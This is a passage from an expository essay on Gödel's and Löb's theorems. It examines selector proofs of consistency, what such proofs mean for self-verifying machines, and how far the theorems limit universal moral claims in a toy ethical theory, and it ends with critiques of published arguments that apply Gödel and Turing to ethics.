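But the truth-based selector also works for an inconsistent theory. Let T be PA plus the axiom 0 = 1, and let D be the derivation whose only line is that axiom. In step 3, T proves that 0 = 1 satisfies the truth definition, because 0 = 1 is an axiom of T. In step 4, T proves that 0 = 1 does not satisfy it. In step 5, T proves that 0 = 1 is not a line of D, although it is D's only line.

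*Serial Properties* applies the construction to every theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA, whether or not the theory is consistent. One such theory is PA with the axiom ¬Con(PA), which has a selector proof of its own consistency even though it also proves that it is inconsistent.

Artemov can correctly say that the contentual argument fails for T because 0 = 1 is false. But we recognize this failure because we already know that the equation is false, and we might miss a failure in a less obvious case. Before Russell's paradox, a contentual argument for the consistency of Frege's axioms would have seemed sound to Frege.

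So the contentual argument supports PA's consistency only for someone who already accepts PA's axioms as true. Artemov similarly writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we trust the theory. He claims that someone who trusts PA can rule out a contradiction in any given derivation without adopting stronger axioms.

### Gadsby's equivalence

Gadsby does not take sides in this dispute, but one of his results shows how little the formal part of a selector proof establishes. Let F(x) be a property that a computer can check. A theory T has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when the theory that verifies the selector proves:

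If T is consistent, then every x has F.

For one direction, suppose that T is consistent and proves every F(x). If some number lacked F, T could also prove that by calculation, so T would be inconsistent. Hilbert used the same reasoning in his reply to Weyl. For the other direction, suppose that if T is consistent, every x has F. If a number has F, T can prove it by calculation. If a number lacks F, T is inconsistent and proves everything.

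Now let F(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". The condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivially true. T therefore always has a selector proof of its own consistency, and if Artemov's proof establishes anything more, that must come from the contentual argument.

The equivalence is more informative when T proves the consistency of another theory. It also explains why PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov in February 2019. If PA had such a proof, it would prove "if PA is consistent, then PA + Con(PA) is consistent". Since PA + Con(PA) has the consistency of PA as an axiom, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The same limit applies to any theory that contains PA + Con(PA), including set theory.

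So some true universal claims have no selector proof. For example, no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA + Con(PA). PA can confirm this for each number by calculation, but it cannot verify any one procedure that produces all these confirmations. PA can verify such a procedure for some theories a little stronger than itself, such as PA with a weakened consistency statement called "slow consistency".

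### Compact and non-compact proofs

In 2019 the logician Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem does rule out. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, answers by distinguishing compact from non-compact selector proofs. A selector proof in PA is compact if PA can prove that all the selected proofs use axioms from one finite list, and non-compact otherwise.

Gadsby observed that a compact selector proof always leads to a proof of the universal sentence. PA proves uniform reflection for each finite list of its own axioms, so if it proves that every F(x) follows from such a list, it also proves that F(x) holds for every x. A compact proof of PA's consistency would therefore give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out. This does not rule out Artemov's proof, which is not compact because it uses induction on more and more complex formulas.

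Goodstein's theorem is a less controversial example. It states that certain sequences of numbers, which can grow enormously, always eventually reach 0. PA proves this for each starting number and can verify a procedure that produces the proofs, but it cannot prove the theorem for all starting numbers at once. Each proof needs induction up to some ordinal below ε₀, and no single ordinal below ε₀ is enough for all of them.

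Gadsby also measured the strength of selector proofs using derivations with the ω-rule, which infers a universal sentence from all its instances. A sentence is provable in PA exactly when PA can verify such a derivation of it with a height below ε₀. For a universal sentence whose instances are selector-provable, the height can also be ε₀. Selectors that produce proofs about other selectors are no stronger.

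The word "non-compact" can be misleading, however. If PA is consistent, every proof the explosion selector produces is a plain calculation using axioms from a short list. But PA cannot prove that the selector will never use explosion, so this selector proof counts as non-compact too. Artemov's definition depends on what PA can prove about the selected proofs, which can differ from what those proofs require.

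### Grobner's three grades

Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends Artemov's method to ZF, a standard system of set theory. Given a derivation, his selector lists the finitely many axioms the derivation uses, finds a ZF proof that these axioms are consistent, and uses that proof to show that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. This works because ZF, like PA, proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, and a computer can construct the proof from the list.

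Grobner distinguishes three grades of uniformity:

1. One procedure produces a proof for each derivation, possibly by explosion.
2. One procedure produces a proof for each derivation by identifying the axioms it uses and proving them consistent.
3. The theory proves the single sentence Con(T).

For a consistent theory, Gödel's theorem excludes only the third grade, and Grobner stresses that he is not challenging the theorem. The second grade is better than the first because each proof gives a reason why the derivation is safe. When the theory proves a finite set of axioms consistent, it also rules out a contradiction in the infinitely many other derivations that use only those axioms.

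Grobner cites a 1986 result by Pavel Pudlák that quantifies the advantage of such general reasoning. Pudlák studied proofs of statements such as "no proof of a contradiction in PA has at most m symbols". The number of texts with m symbols grows exponentially with m, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. Pudlák's results imply that PA has proofs of these statements whose length grows only polynomially with m.

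But the second grade does not separate consistent theories from inconsistent ones. Grobner's theorem covers every extension of PA that is in the language of arithmetic and has axioms a computer can recognize. Some of these extensions are inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including those stating that each finite set of its axioms is consistent.

### Ford's grounded arithmetic

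The computer scientist Bryan Ford's grounded arithmetic changes the logic to allow circular definitions, even one that defines a sentence as its own negation. It avoids contradictions by requiring us to show that an expression has a definite value before we apply certain rules to it. We therefore can't assume "A or not-A" for every sentence.

Ford applied this approach to Gödel's theorems in a 2026 paper. As Artemov describes it, Ford adds a new rule of inference, "adoption", to a version of the system and can then derive a single universal consistency sentence. The new rule makes the system strictly stronger. If the sentence concerns only the system without the rule, the step resembles the one from PA to PA + Con(PA). If it also covers the new rule, the extended system proves its own consistency, which no consistent classical theory containing PA can do in the standard form. Whittle's extended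 theory also proves its own consistency, but with a new predicate for provability.

### Whether this helps machines verify themselves

*Provability of Consistency* claims that selector proofs remove a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI systems. Artemov's 2026 talk in Bern, *Two Models of Consistency*, adds that we need only check one finite proof instead of trusting infinitely many derivations, and that an independent program could check it.

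A program can check that the verifier is a correct proof in PA. But the explosion selector has a correct verifier for every theory that contains a little arithmetic, and the truth-based selector has one for every extension of PA, consistent or not. Passing this check is therefore no evidence that the theory is consistent. Only the contentual argument could provide such evidence, and the program cannot check it.

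Artemov also thinks his result undermines John Lucas's argument that minds surpass machines. But a machine with a selector proof still cannot prove Con(T) for its own theory T, so Lucas would have an advantage if he knew that T is consistent. The older objection, that Lucas has not shown he knows this, is more effective.

Selector proofs also leave the dam controller's difficulty unresolved. They let the controller rely on one checked proof at a time, which it could already do. To approve a successor in advance, it needs the general step from "T proves that the act is safe" to "the act is safe", and selector proofs do not supply that step. Even a proof of Con(T) would not be enough, because a consistent theory can contain a false description of the dam.

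## Universal claims about values, sorted by whether the theorems limit them

We can see which universal claims about values the theorems limit by testing five of them on one small moral theory. The theory, E, is only an illustration, and nobody holds it in this form. It consists of PA, two extra predicates and a list of moral axioms that a computer can recognize. Every act has a number, and for simplicity every number stands for some act. R(a) means that act a is right, C(a) means that it is cruel, and "wrong" means "not right". E's induction axioms also cover formulas that contain R and C. Two of its moral axioms are:

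- ∀x (C(x) → ¬R(x)), where ∀x means "for every x": no cruel act is right.
- C(c): act c, a particular massacre, is cruel.

E therefore proves ¬R(c), that act c is wrong.

| Claim | Can E prove it, if E is consistent? |
|---|---|
| Every cruel act is wrong | Yes |
| Whatever E proves right is right | No |
| E never proves act c right | No, but E + Con(E) can |
| The two previous claims, made about a weaker theory | Often |
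| No argument moves every mind | Yes, if we count every program as a mind |

### Every cruel act is wrong

This claim is an axiom of E, so E proves it in one line. It covers infinitely many acts, but neither Gödel's theorem nor Löb's limits it, because it is about acts rather than proofs.

E can also prove universal moral claims that are not axioms. Suppose it proves that giving one person a painful shock for fun is wrong, and that if it is wrong to do this to n people, it is also wrong to do it to n + 1. By induction, E proves that it is wrong to do this to any number of people.

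Universal principles can still conflict. E would be inconsistent if it also had the axiom that every lawful punishment is right and proved that some lawful punishment is cruel. But people found such conflicts long before Gödel.

### Whatever E proves right is right

E cannot define truth for its own language, so it cannot state in one sentence that all its theorems are true. But this claim is only about rightness, and E has a predicate for that:

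∀x (Prov_E(⌜R(x)⌝) → R(x))

This is uniform reflection for the single formula R(x). Suppose E proves this claim. It then proves each of these lines:

1. Prov_E(⌜∀x R(x)⌝) → ∀x Prov_E(⌜R(x)⌝). We can extend a proof that every act is right into a proof that any particular act is right.
2. ∀x Prov_E(⌜R(x)⌝) → ∀x R(x). This follows from the claim.
3. Prov_E(⌜∀x R(x)⌝) → ∀x R(x). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
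4. ∀x R(x). This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.
5. R(c). This follows from line 4 and contradicts ¬R(c).

We could have reached a contradiction faster by applying Löb's theorem to act c alone. The longer derivation shows more, because its first four lines use none of E's moral axioms. Suppose a lenient theory forbids nothing and only lists a few right acts, such as keeping a promise. If it proves that whatever it proves right is right, it also proves that every act is right, including torture. It may still be consistent, since it forbids nothing.

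By the same reasoning, a theory that proves "any act this theory proves wrong is wrong" proves every act wrong. A theory that proves both claims about itself is inconsistent even if it has no other moral axioms.

E can prove that its approvals are correct within a narrower class of acts, such as repaying debts on time, if it proves that every act in the class is right. The proof is trivial, because if all the acts are right, so are the ones E proves right. If a computer can check which acts belong to the class, this is the only case in which such a proof is possible, as the derivation above shows when restricted to the class.

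### E never proves act c right

E refutes R(c), but E cannot prove that it never proves R(c), because a consistent theory containing PA never proves that a given sentence is unprovable in it. E + Con(E) can prove that E never proves R(c). It proves that E proves ¬R(c), so if E also proved R(c), E would be inconsistent, contradicting the added axiom Con(E).

We do not need a stronger moral theory for this proof. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, a web page by the logician Torkel Franzén, corrects the common belief that only a stronger theory can prove a theory consistent. His example is arithmetic with the added axiom that ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is consistent. This theory proves ZFC's consistency, which ZFC cannot, but neither theory is stronger, because ZFC also proves a great deal that the arithmetic theory cannot.

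Similarly, PA + Con(E) has no moral axioms and cannot prove that act c is wrong. But it can prove that E never proves act c right, because that is a statement about numbers. Someone with no moral views could accept the proof if they accepted that E is consistent.

E + Con(E) also proves that E never approves an act that E proves cruel. This doesn't show that E classifies acts correctly. Suppose one of E's axioms wrongly implies that starving prisoners is not cruel, and another implies that starving them is right. E could then approve of starving prisoners without contradicting itself.

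### The same claims about a weaker theory

Let F be any finite list of E's axioms. For each finite list of its own axioms, PA proves that whatever follows from that list is true, and E proves the same about F because its induction axioms cover R and C. So E proves that whatever F proves right is right. Since E also proves act c wrong, it proves that F never proves act c right.

If E has only finitely many moral axioms, F can include all of them, together with more arithmetic than any ordinary moral argument needs. E can therefore prove that the axioms needed for almost everything anyone would use it for are trustworthy. But it cannot prove the general statement that every finite list of its axioms is trustworthy.

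This does not cover every weaker theory. Suppose we remove all of E's moral axioms, leaving only PA and two predicates that no moral axiom mentions. If PA is consistent, this theory never proves any act right, because it assumes nothing about rightness. But proving that it never proves act c right would also prove Con(PA). If E's moral axioms imply nothing new about numbers, E cannot prove Con(PA), so it cannot prove that this theory never proves c right. The obstacle therefore comes from E's infinitely many induction axioms, not from its moral content.

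### No argument moves every mind

Yudkowsky's claim that no argument persuades every mind is about how minds respond to arguments, not about what follows from E's axioms. We could model a mind as a program that takes an argument as input and outputs yes or no. PA can then easily prove the claim, because one such program outputs no for every argument.

Someone may object that only rational minds matter, and that all rational minds would accept E's axioms. Löb's theorem does not count against this view, because it limits what E can prove about its own proofs, however many minds accept E.

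### What an ethics needs before the theorems apply

We designed E so that the theorems would apply to it. They apply to another ethical theory only if it meets three conditions:

- It has axioms that a computer can recognize, and fixed rules of inference.
- It contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs.
- Its formula for "provable" satisfies the derivability conditions.

The first condition excludes some consistent sets of sentences. *From Heisenberg to Goedel via Chaitin* gives the example of taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. This theory is complete, but no algorithm can list its axioms. Likewise, if there is a complete set of moral truths, Gödel's theorem shows at most that no computer program could list them all if they include the truths of arithmetic. It does not show that the set must contain gaps or contradictions.

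Most moral views also fail the first condition, for a more ordinary reason. We could write one such view as the axiom "an act is right exactly if a virtuous person would do it", but this would not tell us whether any particular act is right. We would also need judgments about what virtuous people do, and nobody has turned these into a list of axioms. Two sensible people can disagree about whether "treat others with respect" forbids a certain joke, and no mechanical check will settle who is right.

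The condition may be easier to meet than this suggests, because someone can meet it without knowing the list. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, defines a theory as axiomatizable if its sentences are exactly those that follow from some decidable set of axioms. So some such list might generate all of a person's moral conclusions even if nobody ever finds it. But a critic who wants to apply Gödel's theorem to that person's views has to give a reason to think the list exists.

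Moral codes rarely mention arithmetic, but the people who hold them also accept it, so we can easily add PA to a code that already has suitable axioms. The theorems then apply to the combination.

The derivability conditions hold for provability in E, but most everyday kinds of approval do not meet them. A court, for example, does not approve everything that follows from its rulings. Löb's theorem would therefore pose no problem if E had the axiom "whatever the supreme court has declared right is right". The danger is that the court might declare act c right.

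### Incompleteness, silence and dilemmas

Franzén spent years answering people who applied Gödel's theorem where these conditions fail. In *Gödel on the net* he reports that the theorem comes up in internet discussions of logic and in groups devoted to politics, religion, hip-hop and cuddling. In the chapter *Incompleteness Everywhere* of his 2005 book, *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse*, he points out that "complete", "consistent" and "system" have ordinary meanings as well as technical ones, so it is not surprising that people see applications everywhere. In a review of the book, Zach quotes a typical claim, that Gödel proved the Bible to be either inconsistent or incomplete. The theorem does not apply to the Bible because the Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic.

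In ethics, "incomplete" often means that a theory is silent about something. If E has no axiom that bears on eating meat, it proves neither that eating meat is right nor that it is wrong. This makes E incomplete in the logician's sense too, but we don't need Gödel's theorem to find this gap, and we can close it by adding one axiom. We could close all the gaps about particular acts at once, for example with the axiom "an act is right exactly if it causes no pain" and a table from which a computer can read off which acts cause pain. Only the gaps that Gödel found, such as those in arithmetic, would remain.

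The paper *Ethical Theory, Completeness & Consistency* (2007) uses both words in yet another way. It calls a theory incomplete if it fails to account for both right and wrong, and inconsistent if it allows an act to be both. In E, calling an act both right and wrong is a contradiction, because "wrong" means "not right". But a theory with separate predicates for right and wrong could imply that returning a borrowed gun to its furious owner is right, because you promised, and also wrong, because he may shoot someone. These two judgments contradict each other, and so imply every statement by explosion, only if the theory also has an axiom that no act is both.

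Suppose a doctor faces a moral dilemma because she has promised to be with two patients at the same hour, and E proves that it is wrong to fail either of them. She must fail at least one, so E proves that every act available to her is wrong. This verdict is harsh but consistent. If E also has the axiom that some available act is always right, however, E is inconsistent and so proves that the massacre is right too. A defender of E would then have to give up either the axiom or one of the verdicts about the promises, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice.

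### A moral question that Gödel's theorem does leave open

Zach admires Franzén's book but worries that readers will conclude that all philosophical uses of the theorems are spurious. He discusses the claim by physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking that no physical theory can be complete because it would have to contain arithmetic. Franzén replied that the theorem shows only that the arithmetical part is incomplete, which leaves open whether the description of physical reality is complete. Zach agrees, but adds that we first have to decide what counts as a physical statement, and that the theorems can be useful once such questions are precise.

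We can make the question precise for ethics too. Suppose E has the axiom that starting a machine is right exactly if the machine will never release poison. We build a machine that checks every proof in E, one after another, and releases poison if it ever finds a proof of 0 = 1. E can prove that "starting the machine is right" is equivalent to "E is consistent". So if E is 1-consistent, it can neither prove nor refute that starting the machine is right.

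This question is about an act, and Gödel's theorem shows that E cannot settle it. If E is consistent, the machine will never release any poison, so starting it is right by E's own axiom. A further axiom could settle this case, but the same question would then arise for a machine that checks the proofs of the enlarged theory.

Turing's work on the halting problem gives a similar result. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop when run on that input. Since we could connect any program to a machine that releases poison when the program stops, no program can correctly decide for every machine whether starting it is right by E's axiom.

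These results need an axiom that makes the rightness of an act depend on an endless computation. They also assume that the machine keeps running, though a real one would break down long before it had checked every proof. Most people would judge the act by its risks. If E forbade building poison machines with no useful purpose, its verdict would be clear.

### Published arguments from Gödel

*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Normative Science Methodology* (Dusseljee, 2022) applies Gödel to praxeology, the method some Austrian School economists use to derive economic laws from axioms about human action. Murray Rothbard also used the method in ethics, and Dusseljee disputes Rothbard's claim that reason can establish an objective ethics. According to Dusseljee, Gödel's theorem implies that the axioms of any such system are unprovable and that we accept them partly on faith.

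The theorem does not state this. Every axiom of a formal system has a one-line proof in that system, namely the axiom itself, so the sentences Gödel showed to be unprovable are not axioms. Dusseljee is right that a deductive argument cannot justify all its own premises, but people knew this long before Gödel.

Dusseljee also argues that if reason could both establish and discover a system of ethics, the system would be complete and inconsistent. But reason could establish and discover a system that doesn't answer every question we can state in its language. Only a theory that answered all of them and met the conditions above would have to be inconsistent.

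Dusseljee also criticizes Hans-Hermann Hoppe's argument that we own ourselves. Hoppe holds that anyone who argues against self-ownership exercises it by arguing. Dusseljee rightly doubts that this proves the principle, but we can see the problem without formal logic. Someone who argues shows that he controls his own mouth, but this doesn't establish that he has a right to control it.

In *The Implications of Gödel Theorem*, John Lucas draws consequences for moral and political philosophy from what the theorem "suggests", and doubts that everything in these subjects follows from some fundamental principle. In a speech quoted in Baek's *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018), he adds that reasoning comes in new forms that we cannot anticipate but can recognize as cogent. This is reasonable as an analogy, but we cannot learn from arithmetic whether ethics is similar,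 and a utilitarian can still hold that one principle settles every moral question.

Lucas also thinks the theorem leaves room for two people to have different insights without either being wrong. This may well be true of ethics, but the theorem is poor support for it. If E is 1-consistent, we can add either Con(E) or ¬Con(E) to it without contradiction. But the two resulting theories are not equally good, because the one with ¬Con(E) proves the false claims that E is inconsistent and that E therefore proves act c right. Zach mentions that Franzén criticized a similar inference, from the existence of incompatible extensions to a "postmodern condition" in mathematics.

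### Published arguments from Turing

To solve several puzzles about the ethics of creating people, Baek defines a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine", which is a mathematical model of a computer program, and a bad action as a program purported to solve the halting problem. According to Rice's theorem, if what some programs compute has a given property and what others compute lacks it, no program can decide for every program whether the property is present. Baek infers that nobody can decide that a good action is good, although we can decide that a bad action is bad. This is supposed to explain why we have no moral reason to create a person who would be happy, but do have reason not to create one who would be miserable.

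The argument misuses the word "arbitrary". When mathematicians prove something about an arbitrary program, they prove it about every program, not about a special kind of program, so Baek's definition does not pick out the good actions. Rice's theorem also does not prevent us from finding out what a particular program does. For example, we can see that a program consisting of the instruction "print 5" prints 5.

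If every action were either good or bad, a program that could always recognize the bad ones could also recognize the good ones by reversing its answers, which would undermine the supposed difference between the two. The definitions also fit everyday morality badly. Saving a drowning child seems predictably good, but Baek has to classify it as avoiding a harm rather than conferring a benefit.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue that machines which learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. He imagines a military drone with three commitments: destroy military targets, minimize collateral damage and respect international law. After the drone decides to bomb an airbase, civilians gather next to the target, and it has to reconsider. If its calculations never end, it will carry out the strike without having reached a new decision.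 Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether the drone will reach one. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time.

The halting problem does not support this. It shows that no single checker works for every program and every input, but the drone's engineers have to check only one program, and they can choose one that is certain to stop. For example, they can have it abort the mission if it has not decided within two seconds. They can also check whether a program will finish within two seconds on a given input by running it for that long.

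Passamonti claims his result holds for every model that learns from data, including neural networks. But a typical neural network that classifies images performs a fixed number of operations on each image and then stops.

Passamonti could answer that a drone aborting because its time is up has not made a moral judgment. But the same could be true of a human officer ordered to abort whenever he is in doubt. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, but Turing's theorem does not show that people are better at this than machines.

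Passamonti's other, more serious worry is that when a machine has learned its principles from examples, we may be unable to tell how it will apply them in a new situation. But that would be just as true of a drone that always decided within two seconds, since it might still decide to bomb the civilians.

### Why unprovable reliability is not evidence of unreliability

If E is consistent, it cannot prove that whatever it proves right is right. A sceptic may take this as a reason to distrust E, or even every moral theory. Franzén discusses a similar argument that, because of Gödel's theorem, we can't know that ZFC is consistent. He replies that this follows only if ZFC proves every arithmetical truth we can know, and he sees no obvious reason to accept that. We might just as well conclude that we know some arithmetical truths that ZFC does not prove.

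Franzén concedes that there will probably never be an argument for ZFC's consistency that most mathematicians accept as definitive, because ZFC contains all the methods of proof they regard as unproblematic, and more. Such an argument is easier to give for moral theories like E, because their arithmetic is much weaker. When E's only moral axioms are the two about cruelty, it is consistent if PA is, and ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

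A numerical example shows how the sceptic's inference fails. Suppose that act c is wrong, and that 100 moral theories each contain PA and prove c wrong. Sixty are reliable, meaning that every act they prove right is right. Another 30 are consistent but prove some wrong acts right, and the last 10 are inconsistent.

The 10 inconsistent theories prove their own reliability, because they prove everything. The other 90 do not, because a consistent theory that proves act c wrong cannot prove its own reliability. So learning that a theory fails to prove its own reliability raises the chance that it is reliable from 60 percent to 60 in 90, or about 67 percent.

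The failure therefore shows that the theory is consistent, which is slightly good news. In practice we rarely learn even this, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends. Knowing that a theory is consistent also would not help us distinguish the 60 reliable theories from the 30 that permit wrong acts. For that, we would have to check which acts each theory permits, for example whether it allows prisoners to be starved.
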